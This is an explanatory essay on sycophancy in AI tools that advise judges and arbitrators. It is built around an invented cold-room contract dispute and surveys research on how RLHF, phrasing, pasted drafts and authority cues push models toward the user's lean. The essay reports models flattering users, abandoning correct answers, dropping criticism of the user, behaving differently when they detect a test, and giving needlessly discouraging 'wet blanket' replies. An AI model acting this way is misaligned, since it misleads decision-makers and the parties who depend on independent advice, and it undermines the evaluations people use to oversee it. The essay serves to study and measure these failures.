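# How AI tools that advise judges, arbitrators and appeal panels may defer to the decision-maker's own lean

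## The decision-maker, the tool and the order in which they speak

Judges, arbitrators and reviewers of content-moderation appeals increasingly use AI systems built on large language models to find authorities, get a second opinion on a point, or draft the reasons for a ruling. A second opinion is useful only if it could have differed from the decision-maker's own view, but language models tend to shift their answers towards whatever the person asking appears to believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When the person asking is the decision-maker, the system can repeat her own view in a form that looks like independent support.

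Judges in some courts already commonly use AI tools. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), though only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

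### An invented case

Pellow, a fishmonger, rents a cold room that failed over a holiday weekend, spoiling his stock. He claims £40,000. The supplier puts the loss at £20,000 and denies owing any of it, because the contract bars a claim unless the customer gives written notice of the fault within seven days. Pellow telephoned on day two. On day three the supplier sent an engineer, who inspected the room and left without mentioning the clause. Pellow's written notice arrived on day nine. The case depends on whether the supplier, by sending the engineer, gave up its right to insist on written notice. Competent lawyers could argue either side.

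Judge Brandt has read the papers and leans towards Pellow. She types a summary of the facts into her court's AI tool, adds that she is minded to find that the supplier waived the clause, and asks for a view. The tool's answer supports waiver and gives reasons. She cannot tell from the answer whether the tool would have given equally good reasons for dismissing the claim if she had leaned that way.

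Judge Brandt is the decision-maker here, but the term covers any judge, arbitrator or appeal reviewer with authority to decide the case. Her lean is the outcome she favours before the decision is final, whether she states or implies it.

### How a text predictor comes to agree

Developers build an assistant like hers in stages. They first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting "base model" can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on sample requests paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare alternative answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward or preference model, to predict those picks, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this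 loop, in which the model writes responses, the company rates them using a mix of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely.

The firm that sells the tool to a court then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Many legal tools also use retrieval, in which the software searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt before the model answers. In Pellow's case, the software might fetch earlier rulings on notice clauses.

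One obvious weakness of the rating stage is that people may like an answer because it agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the classic case for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all five. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To look for the cause, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which answer crowdworkers had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. The researchers also used the preference model behind Claude 2 to score answers to 266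 misconceptions. A persuasive sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias in the ratings becomes a change in the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for training on ratings.) Let p be the probability that the model agrees with the user before this stage, g the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for the others, and β the strength of the training pressure. When β is small, their result reduces to:

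change in the probability of agreeing ≈ β × p(1 − p) × g

The sign of g determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to agree with the user. In tests using public reward models and questions on which the user had a false belief, g was above zero for roughly 30–40% of prompts. For courts, the interesting factor is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model could go either way and close to zero when it is nearly certain. If βg = 0.4, a model that would have agreed half the time now agrees about 60% of the time, while one that would have agreed 2% of the time still agrees less than 3% of the time. The mathematics holds for any behaviour that can be scored, so it applies to disputed beliefs as well as false ones. On a question like waiver in Pellow's case, p is near one half, where the same bias in the ratings has the most effect.

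ChatGPT showed this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o led it to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks likely amplified the shift. The company changed the system prompt within days as a stopgap, then withdrew the update.

Ratings explain only part of the sycophancy, though, and perhaps the smaller part. Sharma and colleagues observed sycophancy before reinforcement learning had begun. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tracked three small open models whose developers publish a copy after every training stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points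 on average. An important caveat is that much of the fine-tuning text came from larger models that had been through preference training themselves, so the smaller models could have learned a tendency to agree from that text.

The ratings also look less biased when examined more closely. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the collection of comparisons that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes from an open website, and 1.5 in a set from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A model can also become sycophantic without any rater being flattered. Developers often use two different "teacher" models to generate the answers being compared.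 Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the gap between the two teachers' sycophancy strongly predicted how sycophantic the resulting model became.

Part of the dispute may come from treating two behaviours as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions. Base models already moved towards a claim in the prompt, but dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from them and appeared with later training. When the user put "I think the answer is X" before the question, the trained models switched to a wrong X on 12–52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched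 on 61–100%. These were mostly small models choosing letters, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a court's tool would behave. The distinction is still useful, because Judge Brandt might announce her lean in the request or might ask neutrally and then push back. The finding that giving way to objections appears with later training is less secure than the finding about claims in the prompt, because Yang and colleagues, who used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, found that base models gave way more often than trained ones.

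### Who yields to whom

As a working definition, sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the user's apparent view without a reason in the evidence. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word comes from litigation in Athens, where a *sukophantēs* was a person who exploited false accusations for private advantage. They object that the term implies a motive, and that researchers who use it hardly ever check how people perceive the model's answers. The working definition does not require a motive.

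In automation bias, a person defers to a tool by accepting its output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, repeats a standard division of the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. Judge Brandt makes an omission error if she misses a binding ruling on notice clauses because the tool missed it. She makes a commission error if she follows the tool's advice when it is wrong.

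Anchoring is the pull that a first number, verdict or draft exerts on later judgments. It can happen without AI, but an AI tool can also supply the anchor. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number before or after the background information and then made an estimate. The score was the estimate's distance from the anchor divided by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means a stronger pull. It averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later. Applied to Pellow's claim, with £40,000 as the anchor and £20,000 as the true loss, those scores correspond to awards of £29,800 and £26,400. Professionals can be anchored too. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved on average about halfway from their own first assessment to the AI's recommendation, and the pull grew under time pressure.

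The two directions of influence can form a loop. Judge Brandt expresses her inclination in the request, and the tool returns it with citations. The answer then anchors her, or it passes her checks because she trusts the system. She ends up more confident, although nobody has added any information about the cold room.

### Rank

The tool is subordinate to the decision-maker, who can reject its answer, rephrase the question or stop using it. Researchers call it an authority effect when a model shifts further toward a view held by someone of high rank or expertise than it would toward the same view from an ordinary user. They test for it by attributing the same claim to different people, for example a stranger and a professor.

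Higher courts can reverse Judge Brandt, and in many systems court managers allocate cases and monitor how quickly judges finish them. If her court's leaders bought the tool and expect judges to use it, departing from its draft may take her extra time or require an explanation. She may then follow the draft in deference to those leaders rather than to the tool.

Decisions also have a rank order, and an appeal panel or a platform's reviewer can overturn the first ruling. But that ruling reaches the panel with a result and usually with reasons, and a tool that summarises the file will have the result in its prompt. The lower-ranking decision can therefore anchor both the higher-ranking body and the tool it consults.

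### The order of work

Suppose the tool goes first, and Judge Brandt finds its draft analysis in the file before she has formed a view. Her lean cannot have shaped the draft unless the tool has a record of her earlier rulings or chats. The risk is instead that the draft will shape her view, through anchoring and automation bias.

Suppose instead that the judge goes first. Psychologists call this sequence the judge-advisor system, though the term does not refer to courts. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the usual form, in which a participant makes an initial prediction, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final prediction. Comparing the two predictions shows how much the advice changed the participant's view. With a chat tool, the initial view may also have changed the advice, since it can enter the prompt. The risk that the tool will follow the judge's view is clearest when the judge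 decides the result and the software then writes the reasons, as happens in the courts of Shenzhen, China.

Or each can work without sight of the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently and a second person breaks any tie. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the arrangement is right with probability:

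ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the first judge is, and where only the AI is. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the total is 0.826, better than either alone. A judge who sees the advice would match that figure by accepting 70% of the right advice that contradicts her and rejecting 70% of the wrong advice that does. The gain depends on the tool's answer being independent of the first judge's. If the tool saw the first judge's lean and repeated it every time, no disagreement would reach the second judge, and accuracy would fall to 0.7.

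### What counts as a distorted outcome

That calculation assumes a right answer, as does much of the research. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three commercial models on mathematics and medical questions, and could separate the cases where a model yielded towards the correct answer (43.5%) from those where it yielded towards an error (14.7%). No answer key exists for Pellow's notice clause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label such claims "contested", meaning that there is substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, but the label alone does not show whether the tool deferred to the decision-maker in a particular answer.

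Without a known correct answer to compare against, distortion has to be defined by its cause. An outcome is distorted if the result, or the reasons for it, changed because of who held a view rather than because of facts, law or argument. Suppose Judge Brandt tells the tool that the engineer admitted in evidence that he knew about the clause. The tool may then properly shift towards waiver, because she has supplied a fact. It would be improper for the tool to shift because she wrote "I am minded to". A distorted outcome may still be the one an appeal court would have reached. Distortion can also affect only the reasons, for instance if the judgment omits the supplier's best argument.

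Researchers can check whether a tool follows the decision-maker's lean with a paired test, in which they give a model the same case twice, change only the stated lean, and compare the answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this with plainly false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all their models rejected the sums when the user gave no opinion and tended to accept them when the user endorsed them. A tool's lean-following rate, written s, is the share of cases in which it repeats the lean regardless of the case.

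A low s is not enough to make a tool useful, because a tool that always found for the claimant would also be unaffected by the lean. A useful tool also needs evidence responsiveness, a tendency to change its answer when a relevant fact or rule changes. If the engineer's visit were removed from Pellow's file, the argument for waiver would lose most of its support, so the tool's answer should change. Testing Judge Brandt herself is harder because she cannot decide the claim twice with a fresh mind. Evidence about human decision-makers therefore has to come from comparing groups of them, or from recording their views before and after they see the tool's answer.

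## How a request carries the decision-maker's lean into the answer

Judge Brandt stated her lean outright. Even if she hadn't, it could still have reached the tool through the phrasing of her question, a draft she pasted in, the papers she chose to upload, or something she had typed an hour earlier. Most of these are ordinary parts of preparing a case, and she might not notice that she was revealing her lean.

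### Stating a view

A decision-maker reveals a lean most plainly by stating it in the request, as in "I am minded to find that the supplier waived the notice clause. What do you think?" Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested how one sentence of opinion affects seven small open models. They added "I believe the right answer is", followed by a wrong option, to multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. The models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, and the least affected model did so 46.6% of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred without the opinion, since a model guessing at random among four options would pick the user's choice a quarter of the time.

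The researchers also changed who held the opinion. The level of expertise the user claimed made little difference, but all seven models agreed more when the user wrote "I am a professor in computer science, and I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same belief to another professor. The average increase was 13.6%. Judge Brandt might therefore get a less deferential answer if she presented waiver as somebody else's argument.

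Wang and colleagues worked out which answer a model would give if processing stopped at each layer, to see where the shift happens. When the prompt contained no opinion, Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the correct answer in its middle and later layers. It never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, and it began to favour the user's option at around layer 19. If larger models work the same way, a judge's lean affects the tool's analysis as well as the politeness of its wording, and the judge could not get an independent view just by telling the tool to be frank.

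Those questions had right answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested choices where either option is defensible, which is closer to the waiver point. The study gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between two job offers, and allowed only yes or no as a reply. Each option took a turn as the user's favourite, so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user wrote "I've settled on" one option before asking if it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

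### Asking for confirmation

A judge who leaned towards the supplier might type, "Notice came on day nine, so this claim fails, right?" The tag question "right?" shows which answer the user expects but adds no information about the case. Parikh first tested tags on 45 models in July 2026 and had extended the study to 106 by early October. The table gives the average share of replies that agreed with the user for three ways of phrasing the question.

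| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is X the better choice? (only X named) | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Is X the better choice? (both options named) | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with X? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, adding "right?" slightly reduced agreement. This effect is fairly new. When the request named only X, the tag raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, it raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's models did not shift from a rise to a fall.

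Newer models don't consistently resist leading questions. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user ended with "right?" and 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the option, though both requests reveal the same preference. Parikh also tried "I'm leaning toward", which is closer to what a judge would write. Of the 17 July models that resisted the "right?" tag, 15 agreed with the stated leaning at least as often as they agreed with the neutral question. The resistance seems to depend on the wording. If developers trained models against requests worded with "right?", a test that used the same wording would fail to detect that a model still defers to other phrasings.

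Sounding unsure doesn't help either. In the form that names only X, "maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than "right?", and the gap was positive in 103 of the 106 models. Some of the gap comes from ambiguity, because "X is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as asking whether X *might* be better, which is true of both options. "I should go with X, maybe?" leaves less room for that reading, and the gap there was still 20.6 points. So a judge who writes "the clause was waived, perhaps?" to keep an open mind may get more agreement than a colleague who sounds certain. The gap appears to come from later training, since Parikh found none in the base models of four open model families but a clear one in every family by the end of training.

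Parikh's tests used one-word answers about cats and job offers, which are very different from a legal memo, and the method cannot separate a "no" from a refusal to choose. The table is still useful to anyone planning a paired test, because it shows that a sycophancy score depends heavily on which question the tester treats as neutral. With largely the same models, the average effect of "right?" is −17 points against one neutral question and about −1 against another.

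### Pasting in a draft

A decision-maker might write to the tool, "Here is my draft ruling for Pellow. Is the reasoning sound?" The draft sets out the decision-maker's lean at length, and the tool has to criticise the user's own work.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured how models' criticism of a person changes when that person is the user. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and wondered if they had behaved badly. In one version, the model commented on "the narrator". In the other, the same post came as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgments when replying to the user, GPT-5 dropped 40.6% and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. Changes in the opposite direction were rare. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a jerk from college, did not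 disclose this and pushed the jury during deliberations. The model called the conduct highly unethical when the juror was "the narrator", but when the juror was the user, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

Another difference between the two versions probably inflates the figures. The narrator version asked for a comment on the conduct, while the user's version contained only the post. A model may leave out a verdict because nobody asked for one, but Judge Brandt would ask for one.

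When the models dropped their criticism on a second set of 400 posts stating unpopular opinions, they hardly ever switched to full agreement. Instead, they found some merit in the opinion or avoided taking a position. A model reviewing a draft ruling might similarly offer a few corrections of style and a mild reservation about the notice period, but not mention that sending an engineer might not amount to waiver.

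### Asking a narrow question

Judge Brandt might express no view and ask, "Which authorities deal with waiver of a notice clause by conduct?" A full and accurate answer from the tool may still mislead her, because she has framed the question as if waiver decides the case. If the engineer filled in a fault report on day three and Pellow signed it, the report might count as written notice within the seven days, in which case waiver would not matter.

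Judge Schlegel, in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, describes this happening in his own chambers. He gave a legal research tool a new writ application and detailed, staged instructions. It had to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before writing a neutral memo that did not recommend a result. Schlegel found the memo careful and useful, with no obvious invented authorities. His law clerk then told him that she thought, correctly, that the matter was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide.

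The tool deferred to the way Schlegel framed his request. This was not sycophancy in the usual sense, because he had not told it which side he favoured. A paired test, which switches the stated lean from one party to the other, would miss the problem because both answers would leave out the same issue. This is one anecdote about one tool, and Schlegel accepts that he could add a check for mootness. But he argues that such a check helps only with problems somebody has already thought of, whereas his clerk noticed this one without being told where to look.

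He also defends the tool, saying he does not want a legal AI system to invent issues or substitute its judgment for the judge's. This is a serious objection to treating all deference as a fault, because the judge, not the tool, has the authority to frame the question. In many courts the parties largely define the issues, and a judge who decides on a point that neither side argued may treat them unfairly. An assistant that disputed the premise of every request would also be tiresome to use.

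Whether the tool should follow the judge's lean depends on what she has asked for. If Judge Brandt tells it to write the paragraph finding waiver, it should argue for waiver, and a lean-following rate of 100% is what she wants. If she asks for a second opinion on whether there was a waiver, her preference is not an instruction, and a tool that adopts it has failed at the task. Real requests are often ambiguous. "Tidy up my draft" might or might not invite the tool to point out that the draft is wrong. Even then, the tool could tidy the draft and add a note that some other point may decide the case, which the judge is free to ignore. Schlegel's clerk did much the same when she told him what she had noticed and left the decision to him.

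### Choosing the papers

Judge Brandt could also write a balanced request, "Summarise the evidence for and against waiver," but attach Pellow's statement and telephone records without the supplier's statement. She may not intend any slant, since someone who thinks the engineer's visit is the key to the case will naturally collect the documents about it. The summary will favour Pellow even if her opinion has no effect on the tool, because the tool is responding properly to the evidence it has. Retrieval can narrow the material further if she supplies the search terms, since a search for "waiver by conduct" may miss rulings that enforced a notice clause strictly.

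The tool might also slant a complete file. *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) raises this possibility for software that summarises case files for police and prosecutors. Laperruque argues that investigators will rely more on tools that affirm their suspicions, which creates an incentive to make tools that do so. He also worries that a prosecutor's AI assistant could become too restrictive about which evidence the defence must see. He reasons from incentives and presents no measurements. If he is right, a judge who never uses an AI tool could still receive a file that reflects an investigator's or prosecutor's lean.

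### When agreement costs the other side

In litigation, siding with one person means another loses, but most sycophancy tests don't include this conflict. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) does. The user tells the model about a bet with a friend over a factual question, gives both answers and asks who wins. The experiment used 100 questions with tempting wrong answers and gave the user the correct answer half the time, so an unbiased model should name the user the winner in 50% of cases. On average across the four arrangements of each bet, a Gemini 2.5 model chose the user 56% of the time, GPT-4o 53%, Mistral Large 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43%.

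Two models favoured the user, and two overcorrected. The overcorrection disappeared when the researchers dropped the bet and compared "Am I right?" with "Is my friend right?" They speculate that human raters had rewarded fairness between people, but they did not test this. The effects are small. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times, but with the randomness setting at zero, so the repeats add little evidence and the real sample is the 100 questions.

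The models also accepted the user's wrong answer more often when it came after the friend's answer than when it came before. The rate rose from 12.5% to 23.9% for the Gemini model and from 17.9% to 24.5% for GPT-4o. People who have made up their minds often put their own view last, as in "The supplier relies on the seven-day clause, but I think Pellow is right that they waived it."

The comparison with a court is loose because a judge is not a party to the bet. But it does show that mentioning the person who stands to lose is not a reliable fix. A tool that marks down the side the judge prefers is no better as a second opinion than one that marks it up, because the judge's lean has changed the answer in both cases.

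### Earlier turns of the conversation

At ten o'clock Judge Brandt types, "Explain waiver by conduct. I have a supplier hiding behind a notice clause." At noon, in the same conversation, she asks for "a neutral assessment of Pellow's claim". The second message is neutral, but a chat tool normally sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model also receives her remark about the supplier hiding.

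Parikh cites earlier research showing that conversational context often increases agreement. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the user's recent mood, supplied either as a note in the system prompt, which imitates a tool's memory of its user, or as an earlier message with the model's reply. A note that the user had been lonely raised the share of critical judgments the models dropped by a further 12.9 percentage points on average, and a note about joy added 7.8 points. Notes affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less than messages did, and an earlier message about distress added 16 points. Judges are unlikely to tell a research tool that they are lonely, but they might well complain about counsel or a long case list, and anger also had an effect.

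Starting a fresh conversation removes the earlier messages, but if the tool keeps a memory of its users, it may still have a record of the judge's views or habits. Staying in the old conversation also lets the judge object to an answer she dislikes, and that kind of pressure had the largest effect on Yao and colleagues' trained models.

### How much current models have improved

Since OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, developers have worked directly on reducing sycophancy. Parikh notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward signal aimed at sycophancy. Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early live tests of GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, according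 to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026).

More recent claims come with fewer numbers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising and may be a side effect of the correction. *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) records Google's announcement that Gemini 3 showed "reduced sycophancy". The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* puts that model level with its predecessor on safety and tone, a category too broad to isolate sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents large gains in honesty, including a rate of misleading statements about its own coding work that is a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's,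 but a tool can report truthfully on its own work and still agree with the judge too readily.

The percentages are relative falls on each company's own tests, so they can't be combined or used to estimate how often a current model would follow a judge's lean. Parikh's figures are a better guide because every model answered the same questions. In the form that named only one option, the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was 16 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 32 for GPT-6 Astra and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. All three were released within months of the study, and newer models did not consistently have smaller gaps. The crude flattery of early 2025 has probably fallen a great deal, but models are still sensitive to how a user expresses a preference, and on a question with two defensible answers this can move the result by tens of points.

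Test scores may also make the newest models look better than they are, because a model can behave differently when its input looks like a test. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

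## Whether a higher-ranking speaker makes a model defer more

Judge Brandt could send her request without saying she is a judge, or she could begin it with "I am the judge hearing this claim." The choice matters if the tool shows an authority effect, which means it shifts further towards a view because a senior person holds it. A model that agrees equally with everybody is very sycophantic but shows no authority effect. Two groups tested for the effect in models of about the same size and reached opposite conclusions.

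### Skill levels and medical ranks

In their experiments on stated opinions, Wang and colleagues also varied the user's claimed skill, using GPT-4o to write introductions for beginner, intermediate and advanced users. A beginner might be "a Rookie in Professional Psychology", an intermediate user could work independently on common tasks, and an advanced user might be "an Expert in Abstract Algebra". Within any one model, agreement varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points between levels. The internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B was also nearly identical for intermediate and advanced users. The researchers concluded that models respond to whether the user states an opinion, and that the user's expertise has little effect.

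Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite with medical ranks. They gave multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams to three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had one version without a hint and four that ended with a line saying that a certain person "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. That person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief medical resident (a senior doctor in training) or a board-certified physician. All four hints gave the same wrong answer, so only the rank changed. Without a hint, the models scored roughly 60%. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect.

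The paper is inconsistent about which questions those percentages cover. It describes them as accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint, but the no-hint score on those questions would be 100% by definition, not 60%. The figures probably cover all the questions. In *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, the same Gemma model scored 62.3% on medical exam questions without a hint and 39.8% with a physician's wrong hint, which is fairly close to the later 34%. The same check does not work for Llama, which scored only 31% without a hint in the earlier study, a sign of how much these baselines depend on the format of the prompt. If the figures do cover all the questions, Llama lost about 75% of its correct answers under the physician's hint, Qwen about 52% and Gemma about 43%. On the other reading, the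 losses were 85%, 71% and 66%, so the effect is large either way.

Joswin and colleagues describe the effect as graded, and it does grow with rank among the trainees. The first-year student changed 68 of Gemma's correct answers, the third-year student 117 and the chief resident 291. But in their appendix they group all three as weak influences and set the physician apart. The earlier study found a similar jump at the highest rank. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 2, 3, 9 and 36 points of accuracy as the rank of the person giving the wrong hint rose. The models may be distinguishing fully qualified doctors from everyone still in training or reacting to the word "certified", and neither study varied the wording enough to tell which.

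### What changes inside the model

Joswin and colleagues used the same layer-by-layer method as Wang and colleagues to find where the physician's wrong letter permanently overtook the correct one. This happened at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The Llama figure is close to the layer 19 that Wang and colleagues found, so the two groups locate the switch at a similar depth, although they disagree about rank.

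Joswin and colleagues then trained probes, small separate classifiers that try to identify the correct letter from the model's internal activity, on runs without a hint and applied them to runs with one. The probes remained almost perfect when Gemma resisted the physician, but their accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% when it gave way. Random guessing among four letters would score 25%, so the internal activity now indicated a wrong letter, presumably the physician's. The researchers call this the erasure of the correct answer. Hints from lower-ranking speakers disturbed the internal activity less.

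In one of the paper's examples, Gemma still reasoned correctly but chose an answer that contradicted its reasoning, which suggests that "erasure" is too strong a word. The model had to choose the expected urine results for a man with type 1 diabetes who had gone three days without insulin. Without a hint, it reasoned that his urine would be low in pH and bicarbonate and high in ammonium and potassium, and picked the option with those values. When a physician endorsed another option, Gemma wrote out the same reasoning and then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high.

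In another example the reasoning changed too. Qwen had correctly identified a baby's caramel-like odour as a sign of maple syrup urine disease. After a physician endorsed an answer that did not fit that diagnosis, Qwen attributed the odour to a different disease that matched the physician's answer. These are selected examples, and the paper does not measure how often each kind of failure occurs. A court would need a different check for each kind. If a memo to Judge Brandt stated the law of waiver correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, she could catch the error by checking the last step. If the tool had misstated the law to fit the conclusion, she would have to check the authorities.

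### Why the two results differ

Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict to three differences in design. First, the skill labels described competence, whereas a board-certified physician holds a rank conferred by an institution. Second, the labels were randomly matched to questions, so a user labelled a junior in machine learning might give an opinion on school biology, while a doctor's opinion is relevant to any medical question. Third, the users in the earlier experiment vouched for themselves, which anyone can do, while the medical hints reported someone else's view.

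None of these differences seems to be enough by itself. The third-person prompts that Wang and colleagues tried drew less agreement, and one of their examples of an advanced user is a professor, which is an institutional rank. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) ran the best test of matching the user's expertise to the question. They gave 14 open models 42,000 factual questions with short written answers. The user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in a different area or not an expert. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the three.

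The differences may still matter in combination. When Seo and colleagues attributed a wrong answer to "an expert in this area" other than the user, the models' accuracy fell 16 points from its 57% average without an opinion. The effect was smaller for every claim that a user made alone, and for wrong answers attributed to ChatGPT. The expert had no title or institution, so attributing the answer to a third party with relevant knowledge may be enough to produce this effect.

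In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) offer a more general explanation, that deferring to a source is partly separate from agreeing with a user. They gave eight models trivia questions with a note that "the verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the note overturned 45–88% of answers that had been correct without it. Notes that sounded more authoritative generally had more effect. Most of the models were less affected when a user who claimed to be a domain expert endorsed the same wrong answer. Neither the note nor the user's endorsement made Gemini-3.1-Pro more likely to give the wrong answer, so this kind of deference is not inevitable in a capable model.

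In the open models, the researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each kind of endorsement and removed it while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the user by 42 points and with the source by 11. Two other model families also showed a separation between the two kinds of endorsement, although the patterns overlapped heavily. The results for a fourth family were too unclear to interpret.

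This distinction explains most of the conflict. Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether a model agrees more with a user who claims expertise, while Joswin and colleagues tested whether it defers to a qualified third party, so their results can both be right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds that when an apparently reliable source contradicts the user in the same prompt, models more often side with the source. The distinction does not explain why third-person experts were *less* persuasive for Wang and colleagues. This may be because they matched experts to subjects at random, but nobody has rerun their experiment with only the matching changed.

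Judge Brandt is the user when she types her own request. If her clerk types it and writes, "Judge Brandt thinks the supplier waived the clause," the model receives the opinion of a third party with institutional rank and knowledge of the subject, much like the physician's hint. The clerk's version could therefore influence the answer more than the judge's own. For the same reason, disguising her lean as another judge's argument would be risky.

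### When the model is unsure

A model may give way because it has learned to please users, or because it did not know the answer and took the suggestion as information. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate these causes in GPT-5.4 and six open models. They asked each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times and recorded how often the model chose each option. From those shares they calculated the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers were:

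H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers going to each option. If the model always gives the same answer, H is zero. If a model were asked about Pellow's case 50 times and found waiver 28 times and no waiver 22 times, H would be about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1 for two options. The researchers then offered the model a new wrong option and asked whether it would switch. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 switched.

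| Subject | Switched when earlier answers were all the same | Switched when earlier answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
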